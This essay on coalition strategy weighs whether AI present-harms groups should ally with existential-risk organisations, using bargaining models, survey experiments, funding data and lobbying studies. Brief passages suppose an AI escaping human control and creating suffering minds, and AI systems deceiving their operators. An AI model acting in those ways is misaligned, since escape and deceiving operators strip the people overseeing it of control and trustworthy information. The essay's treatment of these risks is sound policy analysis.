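Whether a deal is attractive depends on what each side would get without one. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two factions competing for control of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if habitats disappear. Each faction has a 50% chance of winning outright, so if victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each.

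But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least. Each side might then get about 60 for certain. Both gain because each side values its most important demands more than the rest.

A weaker faction can gain as well. Suppose the ecologists would win 80% of the time, so that fighting is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. Tomasik assumes for illustration that if a deal gives the welfarists *w*, the most it can give the ecologists is 100 − *w*²/100. Any deal on this curve that gives the welfarists between 20 and about 45 is then better for both than fighting. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which here is

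(*w* − 20) × (100 − *w*²/100 − 80).

Nash's solution gives the welfarists about 34 points and the ecologists about 88, so the weaker side gains 14 and the stronger side 8. But the ecologists don't have to accept it. If they can make a final offer and stick to it, they can keep almost 96 and leave the welfarists barely more than 20.

The economist Robin Hanson has claimed that every side can expect more from compromise than from all-out conflict. A colleague replied on Econlib (2009) that some people may have a comparative advantage in conflict, and that one willing combatant is enough to start a fight. A faction that is simply good at fighting can still gain from compromise, because it will get a larger share of any deal. The objection is stronger where fighting is itself rewarding. For example, a campaign group that attracts donations by denouncing its rivals may lose money by making peace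 with them.

Some people also gain little from getting half of what they want. Tomasik thinks such people are rare, but there may be many in AI policy. Someone who believes that the first company to build superintelligence will kill everyone would gain little from a law that stops only half the companies. An organisation with this belief would not accept less than a complete halt.

In *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Tomasik recommends helping groups with different values even without an explicit deal, as long as helping requires little sacrifice and the other group doesn't take advantage. He imagines two clubs at a university fair that each consider the other's recruitment harmful. Each can help organise the fair or work only on its own booth. If both help, each scores 10, and if neither does, each scores 7.5. If only one helps, it scores −2.5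 and the other scores 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each club scores higher by working on its own booth whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both help than if neither does.

The calculation changes if the fair takes place every year, because a club that doesn't help this year can expect no help next year. AI advocates also meet repeatedly, in every legislative session. Tomasik warns against being generous to people who never reciprocate, and cites President Obama's repeated concessions to congressional Republicans. A group could follow his advice and still refuse a good deal. For example, it could decline to share a platform with an existential-risk organisation but not oppose its harmless bills.

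### Suffering-focused groups

Suffering-focused groups are a hard case for these arguments, because people who put preventing severe suffering first may doubt that the main goal of existential-risk organisations is good. If humanity survives, it may settle other planets, and a much larger civilisation could contain much more suffering even if most of its members were happy. It might spread wild animals to new worlds or use vast numbers of sentient computer programs as tools. Extinction would prevent this, so reducing the risk of a deadly pandemic could increase expected future suffering.

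Many people would take this conclusion as a reason to reject the values. Suffering-focused writers have also questioned whether the conclusion follows from them. *Common ground for longtermists* (Baumann, 2020) points out that efforts to prevent nuclear war may also make world politics more stable, which would improve the future if humanity survives. If humans died out, aliens with worse values might settle space instead. A person can also prioritise reducing suffering while valuing humanity's survival.

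A pandemic that killed everyone would end technological progress on Earth, whereas an AI that escaped human control might continue it. The AI could spread through space in pursuit of its own goals and, if indifferent to suffering, create suffering minds whenever they were useful. Work on alignment could therefore reduce suffering as well as the risk of extinction.

However, an AI with almost the right goals might do more harm than one with goals unrelated to human values. If its designers told it to create as many happy minds as possible but misunderstood what makes a mind happy, it might fill space with miserable ones. Suffering-focused groups therefore have reason to prefer systems that people can correct later and methods that do no harm if they fail. They could ask for both in return for supporting alignment research. Existential-risk organisations could often agree without giving up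 much, since they also want to be able to correct mistakes.

Baumann lists further aims that nearly all longtermists share, such as concern for all sentient beings, avoiding war between great powers and preventing a permanent dictatorship. He finds them by asking how to improve the future if humanity survives, which sets aside the question the two sides disagree about most. His list is therefore less help with a bill whose main effect is to make survival more likely. A commenter suggested that people might trade jobs where it suited their skills, with a suffering-focused person working on extinction risk and someone without that focus working on fail-safe AI. Baumann agreed that this kind of specialisation could be justified.

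*Why altruists should be cooperative* (Vinding, 2020) suggests that competing factions might each achieve far more of their aims by compromising (80%, in its illustration) than by fighting. Vinding argues, more distinctively, that hostility is itself dangerous, because polarisation, hatred and revenge may be among the main causes of extreme suffering in the future. If so, an angry campaign against existential-risk organisations could raise the risk of the outcome its leaders fear. Vinding thinks people attack rivals partly to show commitment to their own cause, but he also recognises that people who fear confrontation may concede too much.

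These writers belong to a small movement that has a lot to gain if larger groups are considerate towards it. Many of them also moved in the same circles as people working on extinction risk, and some suffering-focused groups adopted guidelines in 2019 on how to discuss their views in public. A trade union has no such ties, but their example is still good evidence that people can disagree about whether preventing extinction is good and find work on AI that both sides want done.

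### Agreement without shared reasons

Some alliances don't require a trade. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an "incompletely theorised agreement" when people agree on a decision but not on the principles behind it. Judges, for example, often reach the same verdict for different reasons. Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They propose that people with near-term and long-term concerns cooperate on selected policies that serve both, without first settling which concerns matter more.

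A civil-rights group and an existential-risk organisation could plausibly both support compulsory reporting of serious AI incidents. The civil-rights group might want a public record of wrongful arrests, while the existential-risk organisation wants early warning of systems that deceive their operators. Neither has to accept the other's forecasts or give anything up, so this is not strictly a compromise. It is easier to sustain than a trade, because each partner wants the measure for its own reasons and will probably support it without much supervision.

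The partners' disagreement tends to return when officials apply the law. Officials must decide whether a biased hiring tool counts as a serious incident, and which reports an understaffed regulator should read first. The bargain may be what the philosopher John Rawls called a *modus vivendi*, which people accept because it suits them for now and may abandon when the balance of power shifts, rather than an overlapping consensus, which they support for moral reasons of their own. Partners can make later disputes less likely by defining the important terms in the bill, but then they must have part of the argument they hoped to avoid.

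### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a present-harms group values its draft provision on hiring software at 10 points and has a 20% chance of passing it alone. The expected value of staying out of any alliance is then 0.2 × 10 = 2.

An existential-risk organisation then proposes a joint bill with a 50% chance of passing. The bill contains a weaker hiring provision, worth 7 to the group, and a rule on testing advanced AI models, worth 1. The expected value of joining is 0.5 × (7 + 1) = 4, a gain of 2. But joining would also lend legitimacy to an organisation the group distrusts, so it is worthwhile only if the group counts that harm as less than 2 points. If the joint bill had only a 25% chance of passing, its expected value would be 0.25 × 8 = 2. There would be no gain, and any harm from legitimising the organisation would make joining a mistake.

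The example so far assumes that the testing rule cannot pass without the group's help. Suppose instead that the partner has enough votes to pass the rule separately if the group stays out or the joint bill fails. The group then gets the 1 point whether or not it joins. Staying out is worth 2 + 1 = 3 and joining is worth 0.5 × 7 + 1 = 4.5, so the gain from joining falls to 1.5.

The group might instead consider its partner's testing rule harmful, perhaps because it would protect the largest companies from competition, and value it at −4. If the rule needs the group's help to pass, the joint bill is worth 0.5 × (7 − 4) = 1.5. Staying out is worth 2, so the group should refuse. But if the rule will pass anyway, the group suffers the harm in either case. Staying out is then worth 2 − 4 = −2, and joining is worth 3.5 − 4 = −0.5, so the group should join if its loss from legitimation is less than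 1.5.

| Situation | Value of staying out | Value of joining | Gain before legitimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bill has a 50% chance | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Joint bill has a 25% chance | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Partner's rule is worth 1 and passes anyway | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Partner's rule is worth −4 and needs the group's help | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Partner's rule is worth −4 and passes anyway | −2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

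The harm in a partner's rule therefore counts against joining only to the extent that joining makes the rule more likely to pass. The group can easily misjudge this effect, and a partner who wants the group's name on a bill has an incentive to say that the bill will pass anyway. The group may also be able to campaign against the rule. If campaigning would reduce the rule's chance of passing from 100% to 70%, staying out and campaigning would be worth 2 − 0.7 × 4 = −0.8, and joining would be better by only 0.3.

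The other figures are just as uncertain. The 20% should include the chance of passing the full provision in later years, since legislators may be satisfied with a weak law and lose interest in the subject. The harm from legitimation is the hardest to estimate, and someone who holds the strict form of the complicity objection would refuse to put a number on it.

### What a bargain needs

A bargain first requires that the two groups share some aims, or at least have different priorities. They are unlikely to reach one if they want opposite things on the issue both care about most, such as whether companies may release powerful models for anyone to download and modify. Pelc points out that polarisation makes such conflicts more common, because people's opinions on unrelated subjects start to follow party loyalty, which leaves little to trade. The same could happen in AI policy if support for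 testing advanced models became a sign of belonging to one camp.

Moral conviction can hinder compromise even where aims overlap. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise, though they may concede in return for another sacred value. The philosopher Juha Räikkä quotes several scholars who doubt that compromise can settle conflicts of principle. Even if they are right, two groups can agree on which clauses to include in a joint bill without ever agreeing on how important future generations are.

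Each side also needs to trust the other's promises. Ord distinguishes factual trust, that the other party will do what it promised, from counterfactual trust, that it wouldn't have done so without the deal. A civil-rights group gains nothing by winning an existential-risk organisation's support for an audit rule if the organisation already meant to support it. Ord also notes that under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, a party should break a deal whenever that has better results, if nobody can enforce the deal and breaking it wouldn't damage the party's reputation. Many effective altruists lean towards consequentialism, so potential partners may reasonably want more than a promise from them.

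The safest arrangement is to put both sides' provisions in one bill, so that they pass or fail together. A promise to support the other side's bill next year is much less reliable, because the partner who made it may have lost interest by then. A joint bill can still lose a clause in committee, so partners should agree in advance which changes would release them from supporting it.

The third condition is that the two sides have roughly comparable power. This isn't strictly necessary, since both factions could gain even when one had an 80% chance of winning. But a much stronger partner can keep nearly all the gain, and one that can pass its bill alone may not bother to negotiate. In the invented example, joining limits the damage when the harmful rule is going to pass anyway, but the partner then has the least reason to offer anything. The group would need something else the partner wants,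 such as influence with legislators whose support the partner will need for its next bill.

### The threat to walk away

A group that is willing to bargain needs to know when it would leave. Suppose the original joint bill still has a 50% chance, but the group loses 1 point from legitimation. If the hiring provision is worth *x* after further weakening, joining is worth 0.5 × (*x* + 1) − 1. This equals the 2 points from staying out when *x* is 5. The group should therefore accept a provision worth 7 or 6, but leave if the partner tries to reduce it below 5. Without the loss from legitimation, it could accept a provision worth as little as 3. A group whose members would be angry about the alliance can therefore credibly demand more for joining it.

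A group's threat to leave is effective only if its partner believes it and would lose something if the group left. If a union's departure would reduce a bill's chance of passing from 50% to 49%, the partner will probably let it go, but if several legislators would follow the union, the partner has a strong reason to restore the clause the union wants.

Permanent refusal provides no leverage of this kind, because a partner gains nothing by improving a bill for people who will oppose it whatever it contains. It may still deny an organisation legitimacy, or lead legislators to offer more to moderate groups, but it can't win a clause for the group that refuses. A union that says it will testify only if the bill covers hiring software gives its partner a reason to add that coverage, which it couldn't do if it refused ever to work with longtermists.

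Publicly denouncing an organisation makes a threat to leave more believable, but it also makes an agreement harder to reach, because members who have heard their leaders call the organisation contemptible will want to know why those leaders are now working with it.

A group may also do better to hold out if it expects to become stronger. Tomasik would not accept a poor deal on wild-animal suffering now, because he thinks the movement against it could grow much larger. But he acknowledges that waiting is a gamble, and compares it to a start-up's decision whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value was below that. Advocates who wait for public opinion to strengthen their position take a similar risk, because a legislature that has just passed one AI law may not want to consider another for years.

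## Measurements of public concern, attention and research ties

Advocates who wait for public opinion to strengthen their position assume that people will keep caring about present harms while others warn of extinction. Two political scientists have tested part of this assumption in survey experiments. Other evidence comes from web searches, grants and papers by researchers in the two fields.

### What extinction headlines did to readers

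*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. All came from the survey platform Prolific, in samples balanced for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which guards against changing them to fit the results.

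One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

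Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The "capability" question covered how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi realised that people might be mixing up probability and severity, so in the second they asked separately about likelihood over the next ten years and impact if the outcome occurred. In the third, they asked all three questions. If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should give immediate risks lower ratings.

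| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
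| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The p-values are adjusted for the 69 hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant. The headlines clearly made existential risk more believable. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are positive, but only one of those six is significant.

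The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance. The third study had more participants, and each rated every statement instead of one picked at random. Its estimate was slightly positive, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 (calculated from the unadjusted p-value of 0.45). A fall as large as 0.42 is therefore unlikely among Americans, though a small one is possible. Half the participants in the second study were British, but the third study had no British participants, so it doesn't show whether Britons react differently.

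*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the finding "rather definitive" and adds that extinction warnings clearly seem to increase concern about immediate harm. The evidence for an increase is weak, since only the first study's result survives the adjustment. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. A commenter on the essay pointed out that warnings about bias might still make people less worried about extinction, which is a separate question.

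Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Their respondents rated immediate risks as more likely and more within AI's capability, but gave the two kinds of risk about the same score for impact. The essay objects that people can think a risk is less likely without being less concerned about it. Most people think a house fire is less likely than a burst pipe, but still take more trouble to prevent the fire. The similar impact scores are also hard to interpret, because a ten-point scale leaves little room to rate everyone's death as far worse than widespread job losses.

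The experiments measured how people answered after reading five headlines. They could not measure the effect of years of such coverage, or of editors running stories about extinction instead of stories about wrongful arrests. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI regulation and willingness to sign a petition, which are closer to political influence, but their article focuses on beliefs about risk.

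### Worry and willingness to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They think this is partly because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. They argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and report that a test of messages on 1,063 respondents supports this. They work for advocacy and communications organisations, so they know the subject well but have an interest in selling better messages.

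This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, because extinction warnings could leave people's other worries intact and still fail to move them to act. If so, existential-risk organisations need popular issues such as child safety and jobs more than child-safety groups and unions need the issue of extinction. That gives child-safety groups and unions more bargaining power, although existential-risk organisations can raise the popular issues without anyone's permission.

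Surveys of experts also give different impressions depending on the question. Hoes and Gilardi cite one in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. But Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes from a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers that they mostly are not. Both findings could be true, since someone may see a 5% chance of disaster and still worry more about misinformation, so people who stress existential risk and people who doubt it can each cite a survey of experts to legislators.

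### Searches, followers and laws in 2023

Google searches offer a rough check, apart from surveys, on whether the surge of publicity about extinction in spring 2023 crowded out concern about AI's present harms. Searches for most of the best-known AI ethics researchers and institutes stayed level or rose, as did searches for algorithmic bias and copyright. This is weak evidence against crowding out, because ChatGPT was also making people curious about AI in general.

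A regression on searches since January 2022 was designed to control for general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. These estimates are valid only if nothing except general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, and a week's news could easily have affected both.

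Prominent critics of AI also gained Twitter followers faster during those weeks, with sudden jumps for Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan. Journalists covering the warnings probably wanted someone to dispute them. Attention to extinction may therefore have helped the critics because they had not endorsed the warnings. A critic who had signed them might have gained fewer followers, though follower growth does not show influence on the law.

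Government agendas included both present harms and extreme risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights in the same months, though introducing a bill takes little effort and most never become law. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. Officials gave most of the summit's risk discussions to extreme risks while the public was still interested in other problems.

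People sometimes compare the dispute with environmental politics, where climate change now gets much more attention than air pollution, even though air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. The share of deaths from air pollution has still fallen over three decades in rich and middle-income countries, though it might have fallen faster if governments had worried less about the climate. The comparison also makes AI policy look better than it is, because burning less coal reduces both climate change and air pollution, whereas testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon does nothing about biased hiring software.

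### Money on each side

Grants to present-harms groups continued after the publicity of 2023. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms but did not specify a period.

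In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, made a larger commitment of $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and DAIR, which criticise the industry, among the first grants from the pooled fund in May 2026. AI Now also received $2 million for work on national security and AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*.

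Funding for AI safety has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

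Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though many are guesses and some money appears twice because one fund gives to another. On these figures, safety funders will give about 18 times as much in 2026 as Humanity AI, whose pledge averages $100 million a year.

That ratio greatly overstates the difference in lobbying power. Much of the safety money pays for laboratory research and computing, and the $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation is partly for work on AI's effects on young people. The present-harms figure leaves out what unions and civil-rights organisations spend from their own budgets, and grants from foundations outside Humanity AI. The gap still matters when a small institute and a well-funded safety organisation try to hire the same policy analyst.

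There is little sign that the safety funding was taken from budgets for work on present harms. Most of it comes from technology fortunes, particularly those of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, while the large established foundations that back Humanity AI have increased their giving. Those foundations might have given even more if extinction had remained an obscure subject, but the totals are not enough to check this.

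The gap may widen. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimated, according to TNW, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away a tenth of that each year, or $37 billion, and 5% of the giving went to AI safety, it would match everything on Manifund's list for 2026. These fortunes depend on the value of AI companies, so a fall in share prices could shrink them quickly.

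### How often papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for their four modes, from confrontation to bridging, in 3,555 research papers. The 1,775 ethics papers were everything the AIES and FAccT conferences had published since 2018. AI safety has no comparable conference, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including papers that had not been peer-reviewed.

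A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the papers and scored each from 1 to 4 for engagement with the other field and for integration of the two. For engagement, a paper scored 1 if it never mentioned the other field, 2 if it mentioned it in passing, 3 if it discussed the other field's positions or made the tension between the fields a major theme, and 4 if this was its central topic. For integration, a paper scored 1 if it stayed within its own field or treated the other only as an opponent, 2 if it touched on both fields' topics or techniques, 3 if it argued that their concerns were connected, and 4 if it built a joint framework.

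Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted scores of 1 and 2 as low. Excluding 19 papers whose full text was unavailable, 95.4% of papers scored low on both scales and were classed as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 were in compartmentalized coexistence, 59 in critical bridging and 32 in radical confrontation.

The 95.4% figure mostly reflects how rarely papers in either field discuss the other. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field, and nearly all the rest mention it only in passing. The scores cannot be used to identify authors who deliberately avoided discussing it.

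The smaller counts are less reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and their initial scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they were convinced, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62 but made the check less independent. They checked only 100 of the more than 3,300 papers classed as disengaged. If the model had wrongly put just 1% of those papers in that group, 34 papers would be missing from the other groups, which is more than the total classed as confrontational.

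Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from ethics, while 38 of the 59 bridging papers came from safety. This fits Häggström's impression that open hostility comes mostly from the ethics side. But the confrontational papers are only 1.5% of the ethics papers, and an ethics researcher might reasonably find being ignored worse than being attacked.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had another language model record the position that each of the 163 papers took on particular risks and remedies. The model coded only 1.4% of these positions as outright rejection. Thirteen of the 38 bridging safety papers discussed public oversight with enforceable authority, such as independent standards for auditing companies. Only one of the 21 bridging ethics papers did, compared with seven of the 26 confrontational ones.

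Someone seeking allies on an auditing bill might therefore find some among the safety movement's harshest critics, and fewer among the ethics researchers keenest on dialogue. The numbers are very small, and nobody independently checked the model's coding, but a scholar's tone towards the other field seems to be a poor predictor of which laws the scholar would support.

### Who writes papers with whom

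In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured co-authorship. From 102,329 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept those containing at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. The safety terms ranged from "power-seeking" to "testing" and the ethics terms from "racial bias" to "copyright", and the more common words let in many irrelevant papers. On 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the safety terms matched 91% of safety papers, with a false-positive rate of 41%, and the ethics terms matched 80% of ethics papers, with a false-positive rate of 56%. A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, leaving 6,442.

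Roytburg and Miller used the same terms to classify papers as safety if they had only safety terms, ethics if they had only ethics terms, and mixed if they had both, as 9.5% did. They scored each author in the same way across all of that author's papers, then studied the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

Of the collaborations studied, 83.1% were within one camp. If the camps were equal in size and people chose co-authors regardless of camp, the figure would be about 50%, so some separation is real. But the method exaggerates it, because it assigns authors to camps using the same papers that link them as co-authors. When two people write a safety paper together, that paper makes both more likely to be classed as "safety" authors.

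The method also hides people who work on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller found that 51% of authors in the network had used both safety and ethics terms. An author with only safety terms cannot have co-written a paper with an author who had only ethics terms, because the terms in a joint paper count for both of them. The 16.9% of collaborations that cross the divide must therefore involve authors who used both sets of terms but whom the analysis assigned to one camp.

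Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on very few people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of these chains. In the abstract, they describe this as 5% of papers carrying over 85% of the connections. However, well-connected people lie on most of the chains in many networks. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains, so the divide between the fields accounts for less than two percentage points of the concentration.

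The distance figures also suggest only a modest gap between safety and ethics researchers. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The share was only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure they were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

Even perfect data on these collaborations would be limited evidence about alliances over existential risk, because few of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted related to extinction, and because unions and child-safety groups write few papers for machine-learning conferences.

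### From opinion and research to policy

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence only about individuals. It leaves open whether talk of existential risk affects institutions' agendas, funding and expertise, or regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. The British summit's programme is an example of how this could happen without any voter changing their mind.

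A direct test would need records of how officials spent their time. A researcher could count the hearing days, staff hours and enforcement cases devoted to discrimination before and after an existential-risk organisation gained access to a committee or regulator, and compare the change with that at similar bodies where it had no access. In the meantime, the survey results would still be useful to a present-harms group, because they make it harder for a legislator who drops a bill on hiring software to claim that extinction warnings have made voters lose interest in present harms.

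Narayanan, a computer scientist who had argued that existential risk was a distraction, now says he was wrong. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes him applying this to lobbying coalitions as well as to individual opinion. He says that since Biden's executive order, the two sides have been "benefiting from each other despite their general unwillingness to work together". His view deserves some weight because he gave up a position he had defended in public, and did so more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published. But it is one observer's impression, and President Trump has since revoked the order he cites as his example.

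According to the essay, the people harmed are instead those worried about extinction, who found it harder to get a hearing by 2025 because the Trump administration and many in Congress disliked "AI ethics" so much that they had become suspicious of the word "safety" too. The essay includes no measurements to support this. If it is true, existential-risk organisations have their own reason to keep away from present-harms advocates, at least while a hostile party is in power.

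Narayanan's observation weakens the case for refusal, since it suggests that the other side's success has not hurt present-harms advocates. It also weakens the case for an alliance, because both sides apparently gained while working separately. An alliance would be worth its drawbacks only if it achieved something that separate campaigns could not, such as winning enough votes to put an executive order's protections into a statute that the next president cannot revoke.

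## Studies of mixed lobbying coalitions and hardline factions in other causes

No controlled study compares AI advocates who joined existential-risk organisations with similar advocates who refused. Political scientists have studied whether alliances can win policies that separate campaigns cannot, but mostly in other causes. The closest evidence comes from studies of groups that lobbied together on subjects such as welfare, health and fuel, and of hardliners in the animal-rights and climate movements.

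### How mixed coalitions have fared

Lobbying in a coalition does not reliably help. In *Power to the Partners*, Dwidar (2025) cites four works from 1993 to 2006 that found either no link or a negative link between coalitions and policy success, and five from 2007 to 2019 that found a positive link. Researchers have since looked more closely at which coalitions succeed.

Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) examined whether 122 coalitions lobbying on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom got the policies they wanted. Some brought together unlike interests, such as business associations and charities, while others were more uniform. The more diverse coalitions succeeded more often than uniform ones on issues with many lobbyists, but less often on issues with few. Junk argues that politicians facing many lobbyists worry more about the trouble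 an unpopular decision could cause, and that coalition partners under outside pressure have more reason to settle their differences. In Junk's account, partners on an issue with few lobbyists still have to coordinate and risk their reputations, but gain less by doing so.

Salience here means activity among lobbyists, which can differ from press coverage. A bill on the most advanced AI models attracts lobbying from companies, investors and campaigners, while a technical standard for documenting training data may attract almost none. Based on Junk's result, a mixed coalition would be better for the bill, and working separately would be better for the standard.

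Most bills in the US Congress die in committee. Political scientist Geoff Lorenz studied over 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, and describes the results in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Committees were more likely to take up bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes. Campaign contributions from the groups' political action committees had no detectable effect, and large coalitions did worse than small ones, other things being equal. An existential-risk organisation would therefore gain little by recruiting ten more organisations like itself. Diversity helped more when different parties controlled parts of the government, since a bill then needed wider support. In California, climate bills were more likely to pass committee when small groups that seldom lobbied wrote letters of support, particularly if the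 groups were of different kinds.

Legislators leave much of the detail to agencies, which must publish draft rules and respond to public comments. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, collected comments that groups had signed jointly on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015, and used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that appeared in both a comment and the final rule. Agencies adopted more wording from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, such as a company and a civil-liberties group. Coalitions of Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups had no such advantage.

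Matching phrases could mean that the comment and the final rule both quoted the draft rule. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), Dwidar describes removing such quotations by hand from about 225 comments, which barely changed the scores. The agency may also have already decided on the change a coalition requested, which is harder to rule out. An early draft of the study found no advantage for coalitions with greater resources, but the published version found one.

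Dwidar found that coalitions had more influence on rules that attracted little attention. This doesn't necessarily contradict Junk's result, because any coalition may find it easier to change a rule when few others are watching, whether or not diversity gives it an advantage. The findings still conflict somewhat, because Dwidar found diversity helpful on average, while Junk found it harmful on issues that attracted little attention. American agencies have to answer comments even when few people send them, so a diverse coalition may be able to get a hearing even when few others take part in the debate.

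*Strange Bedfellows* (Phinney, 2017) offers a closer parallel to the choice facing a small present-harms group. It is a qualitative study of advocates for the poor before the American welfare reform of 1996. The advocates had little money, so they chose unlike partners issue by issue and pooled different kinds of resources with them. In the same debate, some opponents of abortion sided with liberal groups against a "family cap", which would have denied extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. They feared that the cap would lead to more abortions. The Senate removed the cap from its bill in 1995, but Congress went on to pass a reform that ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families. Unlikely allies can evidently change one provision of a bill without stopping the wider reform.

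### Why an unlikely partner might persuade a legislator

Legislators can't read every bill closely or predict who will object to it later. If groups that rarely agree support the same bill, a legislator can infer that it is broadly acceptable. Lorenz applies this to committee chairs, who have few agenda slots and don't want to waste them on bills that will fail. A varied coalition also has contacts in more legislators' districts.

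An invented example shows how much an unlikely endorsement could matter. Suppose a legislator thinks a bill on AI testing has a 30% chance of being broadly acceptable. An existential-risk organisation endorses 90% of acceptable testing bills and 80% of unacceptable ones, so its support raises the estimate only to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33%.

A civil-rights group is choosier. It endorses 60% of acceptable testing bills and 10% of unacceptable ones. If it makes up its own mind and supports the bill too, the estimate rises to

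(0.27 × 0.6) / (0.27 × 0.6 + 0.56 × 0.1) ≈ 74%.

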